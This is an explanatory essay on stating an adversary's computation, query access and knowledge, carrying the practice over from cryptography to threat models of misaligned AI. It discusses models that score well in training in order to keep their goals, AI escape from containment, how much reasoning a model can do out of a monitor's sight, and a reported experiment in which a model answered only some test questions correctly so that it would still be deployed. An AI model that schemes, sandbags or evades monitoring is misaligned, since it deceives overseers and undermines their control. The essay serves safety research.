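# Threat models for AI that specify the adversary's computation, queries and knowledge

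## How cryptography describes an attacker

A threat model specifies who an adversary is, what it can do and know, and what counts as its success. The term comes from security engineering, where a lock that stops a burglar may be useless against a clerk who holds a key. In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, the adversary is sometimes the AI system itself. For example, researchers worry about strategic misalignment, or scheming, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and behaves well to avoid correction. Cryptography, the study of protecting information against people who want to read or alter it, has a long tradition of writing threat models. A careful cryptographer who calls a system secure also states how much computing the attacker can do, how often it can use the system and what it knows. Whether threat models for misaligned AI should state the same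 things is an open question.

The AI systems in these threat models are mostly language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). A program picks one token and repeats the step. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats chatbots and autonomous agents as repetitions of this step. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. In monitoring, an overseer (a person or a trusted program) checks the chain of thought, the answers or the actions for signs of misbehaviour.

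### Why cryptographers began to write definitions

For most of its history, cryptography had no strict notion of an attacker. Katz and Lindell write in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that someone would design a cipher and others would judge it by how complicated or clever it looked. When someone found an attack, the designer patched the cipher, and the process repeated. People could agree when a cipher had been broken, but they had no way to say what security it provided before then.

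The Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of a message by an amount taken from a repeating keyword, went unbroken for a long time. The attack that eventually broke it needs a fairly long stretch of ordinary English. The cipher may still be good enough for short messages, or for compressed files, whose letter frequencies are nearly even, but we can't determine this without a definition of security.

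Katz and Lindell require that the ciphertext (the encrypted message) give an attacker no new information about the message, whatever the attacker already knew. Weaker definitions allow insecure schemes. If encryption only had to stop the attacker from finding the key, a scheme that sends the message unchanged would qualify, since it reveals nothing about the key. If it only had to stop the attacker from recovering the whole message, a scheme could expose nine tenths of a salary database. Even if it had to stop the attacker from recovering any single character, a scheme could still reveal whether a given employee earns more than $100,000.

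Such partial leaks had already turned up in practice. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) gives the example of a card game played over the telephone, with encryption hiding each player's hand. The computer scientist Richard Lipton had noticed that in an existing scheme for "mental poker" anyone could easily compute one bit of information about the hidden cards. If that bit reveals a card's colour, the game is spoiled. Goldwasser and Micali required that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about a message given its ciphertext, it could also efficiently compute without the ciphertext.

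### A security game, step by step

Cryptographers turn such a sentence into mathematics by describing a security game, a contest between the adversary and a referee called the challenger. For encryption, the game works as follows.

1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, say "sell on Monday" and "sell on Friday", and sends both to the challenger.
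3. The challenger tosses a coin to select one of the two, encrypts it and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The adversary computes whatever it likes, within its limits, and then names the message it thinks the challenger encrypted.

The messages must have equal length because practical encryption does not hide length, and an adversary that only measures the ciphertext's length should not count as breaking the cipher.

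An adversary that ignores the ciphertext and guesses will win half the time. Its *advantage* is how far it departs from that:

advantage = | Pr[the adversary wins] − 1/2 |

An adversary that wins 57 games in 100 has an advantage of 0.07. Many texts double this figure so that it runs from 0 to 1. The doubled figure is the probability that the adversary answers "Friday" when the message was "Friday", minus the probability that it answers "Friday" when the message was "Monday". Wu's university course note *Cryptographic Definitions* defines advantage as a difference of this sort.

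The same format works for other tasks. Shoup (2004) describes security in general as requiring that the probability of some event in the game stay very close to a target, typically 0, 1/2 or the probability of an event in some other game. The natural target for forging a digital signature is 0, because a blind guess almost never works.

Letting the adversary write both messages removes the need to estimate what a real attacker already knows. The adversary then lacks only one bit, the result of the coin toss that chose which message to encrypt. If it cannot determine that bit, an eavesdropper who starts out knowing less about the message cannot do better.

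### Computation

Some ciphers are secure in this game even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon considered an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and called a system perfectly secret if intercepting the ciphertext does not change the probabilities the enemy assigns to the possible messages.

The one-time pad meets that standard. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, tosses a coin for each bit to make a key of the same length, and flips every message bit whose key bit is 1. For any ciphertext and any message of that length, exactly one key turns the message into the ciphertext, and all keys are equally likely. The ciphertext is therefore equally likely whether the message was "sell on Monday" or "sell on Friday". The adversary's advantage is zero, no matter how much computing power it has.

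The drawback of perfect secrecy is the key it requires. Shannon proved that there must be at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a one-gigabyte file needs a one-gigabyte key, which the two parties must have shared beforehand. Bloemer (2006) adds that each key can be used for only one message.

Most encryption in daily use gives up perfect secrecy so that keys can be short. When the key is much shorter than the message, an adversary with unlimited time can always try every key until one produces sensible text, and an adversary with almost no time can guess a single key and occasionally be right. Katz and Lindell explain that practical definitions of security therefore cover only adversaries that run for a feasible time, and that they allow a very small probability of success.

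One approach, called *concrete*, expresses these concessions as explicit numbers. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no adversary running for time at most t breaks it with probability greater than ε.

A cipher is ideal if no attack on it beats trying keys one after another. With a 128-bit key there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so an adversary that tries t of them finds the right one with probability t/2¹²⁸. An adversary that makes 2⁸⁰ guesses succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 281 trillion. The fastest supercomputer when Katz and Lindell were writing performed about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would have taken about two years to perform 2⁸⁰ of them. A machine a thousand times faster would perform roughly 2⁹⁰ in the same time, which raises the probability to 2⁻³⁸, or about one in 275 billion. Anyone who thinks the designers underestimated the attacker can recompute the probability with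 a larger t.

Such figures still need careful reading. If a vendor promises that nobody can break a scheme within five years, Katz and Lindell would want to know what sort of computer the estimate assumes and whether it allows for future hardware improvements. The promise also doesn't cover an adversary that runs for ten years, which might succeed easily.

Theorists often prefer an *asymptotic* form, which uses a security parameter n instead of fixed numbers. One can think of n as the length of the key. An adversary counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. A probability counts as negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually drops below 1/p(n) and stays there. A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage.

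Asymptotic security only has to hold for large enough n, so a scheme can meet the definition and still be breakable at small n. Katz and Lindell imagine such a scheme, which an adversary can break with probability 2⁴⁰ · 2⁻ⁿ by working for n³ minutes. At n = 40 the attack takes about six weeks and always works, and at n = 50 it takes three months and works about one time in a thousand. Whoever deploys the scheme has to choose a value of n, and that choice depends on concrete figures like these.

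The asymptotic form shows how faster computers for both sides can help the defender. In another of Katz and Lindell's examples, the honest parties need 10⁶ · n² processor cycles, while an adversary that runs for 10⁸ · n⁴ cycles succeeds with probability at most 2^(−n/2). On 2 GHz machines with n = 80, the honest parties wait 3.2 seconds, and the adversary works for about three weeks for a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If everyone switches to 8 GHz machines, the honest parties can double n to 160 and still wait 3.2 seconds, but the adversary then needs more than 13 weeks for a chance of at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The defender benefits because the defender chooses n, and the computation needed for an attack grows faster with n than the computation needed for honest use.

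### Access

In the game above, the adversary saw only one ciphertext. Real attackers often get more, and cryptographers classify attacks by how much. In a *ciphertext-only* attack, the adversary sees only ciphertexts. In a *known-plaintext* attack, it also has some messages together with their encryptions. This happens easily when two parties open every conversation with the same greeting, or when a company encrypts an earnings report that it will publish next week. In a *chosen-plaintext* attack, the adversary obtains encryptions of messages it picks itself. In a *chosen-ciphertext* attack, it can also submit ciphertexts and learn something about what they decrypt to.

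The game represents this extra access as an oracle, which answers requests without revealing how it works. Each request is called a query.

A cipher that is secure against an adversary with no queries can become insecure if the adversary is allowed just one. Suppose a cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary asks the oracle to encrypt "sell on Monday", then uses that message as one of its two in the game and compares the ciphertexts. It wins every time, with almost no computation. Goldwasser and Micali's "Probabilistic Encryption" solves this by having the sender use fresh randomness for each encryption, so that every message has many possible ciphertexts.

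Chosen ciphertexts are more dangerous still. In counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, the sender uses a short key to generate a long stream of random-looking bits and then treats the stream as a one-time pad. The adversary takes the ciphertext it has to identify, flips the last bit and asks for a decryption. The rules forbid it to submit the original ciphertext, but they allow this altered one. It receives the original message with the last bit flipped, which is enough to identify the ciphertext. Whether counter mode is secure therefore depends on the attack. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, proved strong bounds for counter mode against chosen plaintexts, but noted that neither it nor the two other methods they analysed is secure against chosen ciphertexts.

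That paper also argued for counting queries separately from computing time. Earlier authors had left queries out because an adversary that runs for time t cannot make more than t of them. Bellare and colleagues objected that the two resources are very different in practice, since genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts are usually harder to obtain than processor time. Their definitions therefore have separate parameters for running time, the number of encryption and decryption queries, and the amount of text the adversary sees in reply. In a typical result, any attacker that runs in time t and makes q queries has advantage at most ε.

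Their analysis of cipher block chaining, another widely used method, shows why the separate count is useful. Even if the underlying block cipher is ideal, an adversary that has seen n blocks of ciphertext, each b bits long, can reach an advantage of roughly n²/2ᵇ on a scale from 0 to 1. With 64-bit blocks, the size in the older DES standard, the advantage is 2⁻²⁴ after eight megabytes. After about 34 gigabytes it is close to 1, and the scheme is no longer guaranteed to be secure. A longer key does not help, because key length does not appear in the formula, so the protection comes from limiting how much data is encrypted under one key.

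### Knowledge

The convention about what the adversary knows dates from 1883, when August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The one now named after him is that the system must not require secrecy, and the enemy may steal it without causing trouble (translated in Petitcolas 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). In its modern form, the principle is that security should depend only on the key, and that everything else, including the algorithm, should be treated as public. Petitcolas draws a more general lesson, that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

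Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system, and defended this against the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which cipher they face. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because an enemy will find out the system sooner or later. He added that if the enemy is unsure which type of cipher the sender used, one can represent that uncertainty by treating the choice of type as part of the key and giving each possibility a probability.

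With computation, access and knowledge in place, cryptographers leave the adversary's strategy open. Katz and Lindell insist on this, on the ground that nobody can foresee what attackers will try and that past attempts to do so have failed. A proof has to cover every strategy that the stated powers allow, including ones nobody has thought of. (For protocols with several participants, some definitions do add how far the adversary will depart from the rules, with grades from semi-honest through covert to malicious.)

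### Assumptions and what a reduction proves

The one-time pad can be proved secure by counting keys. No comparable proof exists for ciphers with short keys, because it would have to show that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular problem, and complexity theory is very far from proving such results. Goldwasser and Micali noted in 1984 that the field had not even proved a nonlinear lower bound for any natural NP-complete problem, meaning a proof that solving it takes more than a fixed number of steps per unit of input.

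Cryptographers therefore start from a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. The most basic is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The MIT lecture slides *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026) give as a candidate the function that maps x to gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by a large prime p. Computing the remainder is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to recover x from it on an ordinary computer.

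A *reduction* is an argument that the cipher is secure if the assumption holds. It gives a way to convert any successful attack on the cipher into an efficient method for solving the supposedly hard problem, so if no such method exists, no such attack exists either.

For example, suppose a program takes the encryption of a random message, predicts whether the message has an odd or even number of 1s, and is right with probability 1/2 + δ. An adversary can use this program to play the two-message game. It picks a random message, flips the last bit to make a second, and submits both. Exactly one of the two has an odd number of 1s, so the adversary runs the program on the challenger's ciphertext and names the message that matches the prediction. This wins with probability exactly 1/2 + δ and takes barely longer than running the program. So if no efficient adversary has a real advantage in the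 game, no efficient program can predict this property of a message noticeably better than chance. The argument treats the program as a black box, so it applies however the program works.

Goldwasser and Micali extended the chain by one step, to a problem in number theory. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some perfect square is divided by N. Someone who knows the primes can test for this quickly, but for a suitable class of numbers, nobody knows an efficient test without them. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the sender encrypts one value of a bit as a random square and the other as a random non-square.

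An adversary that can read such bits slightly better than chance can be used to test whether a given number is a square. The tester presents the number to the adversary as a ciphertext, then multiplies it by a random square, which disguises the number without changing whether it is a square, and presents it again. After enough repetitions, the adversary's errors average out and the tester learns the answer. An attack on the encryption would thus solve a problem on which number theorists had made little headway despite enormous effort.

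Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a "win-win" because either the scheme is secure or someone has learned how to solve a famous problem. This doesn't prove that the scheme is unbreakable, and its value depends on the assumption being precise enough for other people to attack. Katz and Lindell prefer an old assumption to a new one, and a simple statement about numbers to an assertion that a complicated scheme is safe, because many people will have tried and failed to refute the simple statement. If turning an attack on the cipher into a solution of the hard problem multiplies the work a millionfold, the problem's hardness is correspondingly weaker evidence that the cipher is secure. Bellare and colleagues point out that an inefficient reduction leaves users with either longer keys and slower encryption or weaker assurance.

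Katz and Lindell warn that even a correct proof of this kind may guarantee nothing about the deployed system if the threat model understates what the adversary can do. An attacker who faces a provably secure scheme knows to look for weaknesses in the assumption or in the gap between the security definition and real conditions. Katz and Lindell consider this a strength of the method because defenders know to look in the same two places.

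Cryptographers have recently begun to apply this method to machine learning. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose the same steps for questions about whether to trust a model: define the task, model the adversary, say what a trustworthy solution is, then build one and prove it sound under a stated assumption. They plan for the adversary's worst possible strategy but limit its computing time. Villa and colleagues define a security game for language models in which a list of switches specifies the adversary's powers, such as whether it can see the model's internals (white-box access) or only its inputs and outputs (black-box access), and whether it can tamper with the training data or the prompt. In their account, the malicious party is always someone other than the model, and they class harm from the model's own failings, with no attacker present, as a safety problem. A scheming model fits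 neither category well, because the model itself is the attacker.

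## Strategic misalignment as one category or many

Researchers who write about misaligned AI usually define this attacker by its motives. An influential example is the "schemer", which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as a model that tries to do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

### What makes a model a schemer

During training, a program gives a model's behaviour a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Carlsmith uses "episode" for the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Training does not penalise the model for ignoring what happens afterwards. He assumes that the model has goals in the sense that it makes plans to bring something about and carries them out.

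The same training could produce other kinds of model that also score well. Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. If its goal is simply to get the coins, Carlsmith calls it a *training saint*. If its goal is something else that usually went along with coins in training, such as getting anything shiny, and it doesn't aim for reward, he calls it a *misgeneralized non-training-gamer*. If its goal is the reward itself, it is a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*. A schemer also aims for reward, but as a means to some other goal.

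Carlsmith sets three conditions for scheming. The model must have situational awareness, which includes understanding that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about consequences beyond the episode, and it must aim for reward because it expects this to gain power for itself or other AI systems.

The usual explanation for the last condition is that a model may want to protect its goals. Carlsmith borrows a 2019 example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers train a robot to go to place A but the robot wants to go to place B. If it heads for B during training, the training process will change it, so it goes to A until training stops and to B from then on. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, because training keeps adjusting even a model that scores well and might alter its goals anyway.

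His main reason for concern is that a very wide range of goals could motivate scheming, while only a few would lead a model to score well honestly. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods, and called this a gut estimate.

Carlsmith treats the extra computation that scheming requires as a disadvantage for schemers. A schemer has to work out why scoring well serves its aims and keep checking whether an apparent chance to escape is real or a trap. In a toy calculation, he supposes that a network can take at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input, and that working out why to score well takes ten of them. Scheming then uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone towards the reward. Schemers have an offsetting advantage, since many goals would lead to scheming and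 training can therefore produce a very simple one, but Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most a millionth of a large model's parameters. He suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage of scheming by giving models less time, or by making them plan in text that people can read.

The definition doesn't specify a model's resources. A model that can take ten hidden reasoning steps and one that can take ten million are both schemers if they have the same aim, although the second would be much harder to catch.

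### Sorting risks by intent

Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also starts from motives. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- Misuse, where a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use one to attack a country's infrastructure.
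- Misalignment, where the AI system itself causes harm and knows that the developer would not want it. For example, it might give answers that it knows are wrong but that will survive checking.
- Mistakes, where the system does not realise that its actions will cause harm. An AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
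- Structural risks, where harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

These areas differ mainly in which actor, if any, has bad intent. Shah and colleagues chose this division because the defences against a malicious person differ from those against a malicious AI system. They do not treat it as a strict classification. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its own weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

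Shah and colleagues' misalignment area covers both models that hide what they are doing and models that make no attempt to, and it counts even an instinctive bias as "knowing". Their limit on capability applies to the plan as a whole. They have in mind systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they say their approach need not hold against arbitrarily capable AI. They also treat a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, which partly specifies its access. But their definition of misalignment does not grade systems by how much they can compute or how many attempts they get.

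Others have complained that the category is too coarse. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno points out that people use "misalignment" for behaviours that differ greatly in seriousness and purpose. He proposes a spectrum from ordinary errors, through strategic deception in the service of some goal, to a lasting objective incompatible with human control. He places the worst cases so far in the middle. This divides the category more finely, but still by what the system is trying to do.

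### Why state the adversary's resources

Anyone who tests a defence has to choose an attacker to test it against. Shah and colleagues describe a control evaluation, in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) prompts or retrains a model to attempt a stand-in for serious harm, and the developers see how far it gets. The result applies to that model, with the number of attempts and the information the red team gave it. If the developers report only that the defence stops misaligned models, nobody can tell whether the result holds for the next model if it can reason for longer.

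Developers already make informal allowances for real attackers being stronger than testers. When Shah and colleagues discuss human misuse, they note that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers, so they give the testers compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. The size of these advantages should depend on the real attacker's strength, which the threat model has to specify.

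Some cryptographers want to replace much of this testing with proof. In 2026 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot establish that whole classes of failure are absent. They want AI safety to move, as encryption did, from patching to definitions and proofs, including proofs of what is impossible. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions into larger systems. So far this is a research programme, and RESI has named only possible directions for it, including verifying delegated work.

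No defence can protect against every possible adversary. Even the one-time pad, which withstands unlimited computing power, fails against an adversary that has the key. *The Historical Teams Framework for Alignment Research*, a post on an online forum, argues that people in AI safety mostly imagine adversaries with unlimited abilities. They have a reason to, since AI capabilities may have no meaningful ceiling, but the habit makes it hard to build up the field incrementally. In computer security, by contrast, people ask whether they are defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, or someone less formidable. The post recommends that every alignment project name the class of adversary it is supposed to stop.

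The post, rather eccentrically, specifies an adversary as a team of historical figures who cooperate perfectly and have all modern knowledge. Napoleon escaped from his first island exile, on Elba, but not from his second, on St Helena. By analogy, people who try to confine an AI system of fixed ability will probably fail the first time and may succeed the second, if they survive the first failure. For an AI system with the skills of the magician Harry Houdini, the post suggests a supervisor with the same skills and thinking speed who isn't colluding with it. The analogy proves little about AI, but it shows that one can say what a defender would need once the adversary has limits.

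A 2022 blog post ranks AI adversaries in four tiers. The weakest is a system built by scaling up the methods of the time. It has absorbed most of what is on the internet, but it learns mainly by trial and error and can only do calculations that fit into one fixed pass through its network. A second-tier system can read about an algorithm in a research paper, implement and run it, and spend longer on harder problems. The third tier is a superintelligence with the scientific output of a whole civilisation. It still can't solve the hardest computational problems quickly, and it needs new data to invent technology far beyond what people know. The top tier is a hypothetical agent with unlimited computation, which could search every possible program for one that defeats the defences.

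These tiers make it easier to assess a defence. A containment method that works only because the system cannot run its own code defends against only the weakest tier. Researchers who accept only methods that might work against the top tier would reject those that work only against lower tiers, including any that would stop the systems they actually face. Today's AI agents write and run code, and many models reason at length before answering, so they already exceed the bottom tier in those respects.

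### Ranking attackers by people, time and money

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of advanced models' weights, ranks human attackers in more detail. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories by what the attackers can spend on a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
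|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers trying their luck |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
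| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND then defined five security levels, one for each category of attacker, so Security Level 3 should withstand OC3. To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each category of attacker. A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the technique it counters. Eight techniques are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can do without the defences against them.

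RAND has since extended the scheme. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the research ideas behind AI systems, which can leak through a single conversation. It keeps the five categories of attacker, renames the original levels "weight security levels", and adds a parallel set of "insight security levels" for ideas. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The two highest insight levels could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, so preparing for a stronger attacker than necessary is expensive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top level into specific requirements, which supplement a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST.

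RAND's researchers acknowledge that a single scale is a simplification. They put insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though a disgruntled employee has much less money and much more access. A misaligned AI system would be even harder to place on the scale. It may start with an insider's access and have expert knowledge of many fields, and a budget in dollars is a poor measure of what it can do. Separate limits on computation, queries and knowledge, like those that Bellare and colleagues used for encryption, would describe it better than a single rank.

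Motives still matter when a threat model specifies the adversary's resources. A reward-on-the-episode seeker and a schemer may have the same computing power, but the reward seeker has no reason to give up reward now for something after the episode, while the schemer might behave well for months as it waits for an opportunity. A threat model also has to state what counts as success for the adversary, which depends on the adversary's goals.

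### Unknown and rising resources

Napoleon was no more capable on St Helena than on Elba, but AI systems improve, and their developers may not know exactly how capable they are. A ranking could therefore create false confidence if people rely on a defence against one tier when the system already belongs to the next.

Capability tests do not fully solve this, because a model may fail them on purpose. CSIS describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model read that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test and decided to answer only some of the questions correctly.

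Strong adversaries are hard to assess even when they are human, and RAND's ranking of attackers from OC1 to OC5 is least reliable for those that would do the most damage. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the most advanced attacks never become public, so estimates drawn from known cases will be too low. Prices can also mislead, because a way of breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop but much less for a state that already has one and can reuse it.

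Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, leaving little time to notice new problems. They still think planning ahead is possible, because they expect capabilities to grow without large jumps relative to computing power and research effort. If they are right, developers could attach a capability limit to each safety claim and withdraw the claim before a new system exceeds that limit. If capabilities jump, developers may not learn that a system has exceeded the limit until it is too late. Leaving the limit out of the claim would not help, because a defence tested only on weaker models has a limit even if developers don't state it.

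### Adversaria and Basinland

Alignment may also not be an adversarial problem at all. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* contrasts two extreme possibilities. Edmund Lau wrote it up from an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Irving took the format from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which assumptions about hard computational problems are true.

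In the world Irving calls Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training and deployment produce capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they intended. Defences have to hold in the worst case, and a single weakness can be fatal.

In Basinland, alignment is still hard, but nothing is working against the developers. Training has many "basins of attraction", which are like valleys that a ball can roll into. Developers can tolerate some error because they only need to get a model close enough to a good basin for automated methods and other AI systems to pull it the rest of the way.

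There is an argument against tiers in each world. Irving warns that partial solutions are dangerous in Adversaria because they create a false sense of security, and a defence that works only up to a certain tier is a partial solution. In Basinland, partial solutions can add up to something that works, but a list of the adversary's resources gives little information about whether training has ended up in the right valley.

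Irving says that we don't know which world we are in, and that the answer may depend on how people train and deploy AI systems. Basinland is not safe either, so monitoring would still matter there. These points favour methods that are useful in both worlds. The talk also credits methods that help "up to a known breaking point", particularly when people understand where that point is. A limit on the adversary's resources is one way to state a breaking point. The false sense of security that Irving warns about is more likely when people forget the limit or never state it.

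Irving has since started Resolution, a nonprofit, with colleagues from the UK institute and from Timaeus, which applies the mathematics of learning to alignment. One of their aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so the founders plan to prove theirs under assumptions about the training process. As with asymptotic security in cryptography, such a theorem would not by itself establish how much time and data are enough. The founders are pursuing several approaches because they know of none that is highly likely to succeed on its own.

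## How much a model can compute without showing its reasoning

Monitoring works best when a model has to write out its plans before it can act on them. A threat model for a misaligned system should therefore state how much computation the system can do between outputs an overseer can read. In estimating the burden that scheming places on a model, Carlsmith simply assumed that a network could take 10,000 sequential steps for each input. Researchers can now calculate such limits for real models.

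### Why long reasoning passes through text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and sends these through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention, and then processes the result. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A forward pass involves a lot of arithmetic, but the model does most of it in parallel. Only the layers must run one after another, and there are often just a few dozen of them.

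A limit on sequential steps hardly matters for some tasks. Enough helpers working at the same time can add up 1,024 numbers in ten rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. But suppose someone squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by the product of two large secret primes, and repeats this a million times. Without the primes, nobody knows how to get the answer much faster than by doing the squarings in order, even with many helpers.

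A transformer can't finish a chain like that in one forward pass. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. While processing a new token, the model can use the activations of earlier ones, but each layer receives only what lower layers have computed, so using them adds no further steps. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working people jot down during a hard maths problem.

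Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if a task needs enough dependent steps, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into the chain of thought, where an overseer can look for signs of misbehaviour. They warned that this opportunity for oversight might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

### Circuit depth

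To use this argument in a threat model, one needs to quantify how much serial computation a model can do between tokens. Counting layers gives a rough measure, because people disagree about what a layer is, and an attention layer involves more dependent steps than a simple one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) borrowed a more exact measure from complexity theory in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

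A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind allow a gate to combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or to apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate has its own processor, depth is roughly the time the computation takes.

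Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a neural network f is the depth of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without this condition, a gigantic table listing the right output for every input would count as a shallow circuit.

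Complexity theorists have shown that a transformer working without a chain of thought can compute only what shallow circuits can. Depending on the assumptions, the depth of these circuits stays constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that circuits this shallow cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices made under uncertainty.

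This belief is an unproved hardness assumption, like those behind most ciphers. The results are also asymptotic, so they don't identify any specific plan that a given model can't make in one forward pass.

### Calculating opaque serial depth

A model that writes 50,000 tokens before answering has done a very long serial computation, but an overseer can read it at 50,000 points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the whole run as one large circuit, made of many copies of the network, and mark the nodes that people can interpret. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. Each marked node u is some function f_u of the marked nodes that feed into it, and

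opaque serial depth = maximum, over marked nodes u, of Depth(f_u)

For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought becomes.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. An algorithm can find such a circuit.

1. Start at a marked node and trace the computation backwards through everything that feeds into it. Stop each path when it reaches another marked node.
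2. Give each operation on one or two numbers a depth of 1. An operation that combines n numbers, such as a sum, gets a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because one can do it in pairs.
3. Add the depth of each operation to the largest total among its inputs.
4. Repeat this for every marked node and take the largest total.

The network used to illustrate the method has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The hidden neurons apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

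- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies ReLU (1), for a total of 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights, all at once (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making a network wider adds much more computation than depth. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, the sums would take ten rounds instead of two and the bound would rise to 25, while the number of weights between the hidden layers would grow from 16 to more than a million.

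The same holds for full-sized models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models with public weights. The smallest version has about a billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of these layers, the model looks back over at most 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. In the other four it looks back over the whole text, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T for a text of T tokens. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add another 48, which gives

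depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, the bound on depth is 4,490, and doubling the length would add only 8. The 27-billion-parameter version has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is 11,662, only about 2.6 times as high. These figures are close to Carlsmith's guess of 10,000, but each step here is a single arithmetic operation, and a step of reasoning in the everyday sense presumably takes many of them.

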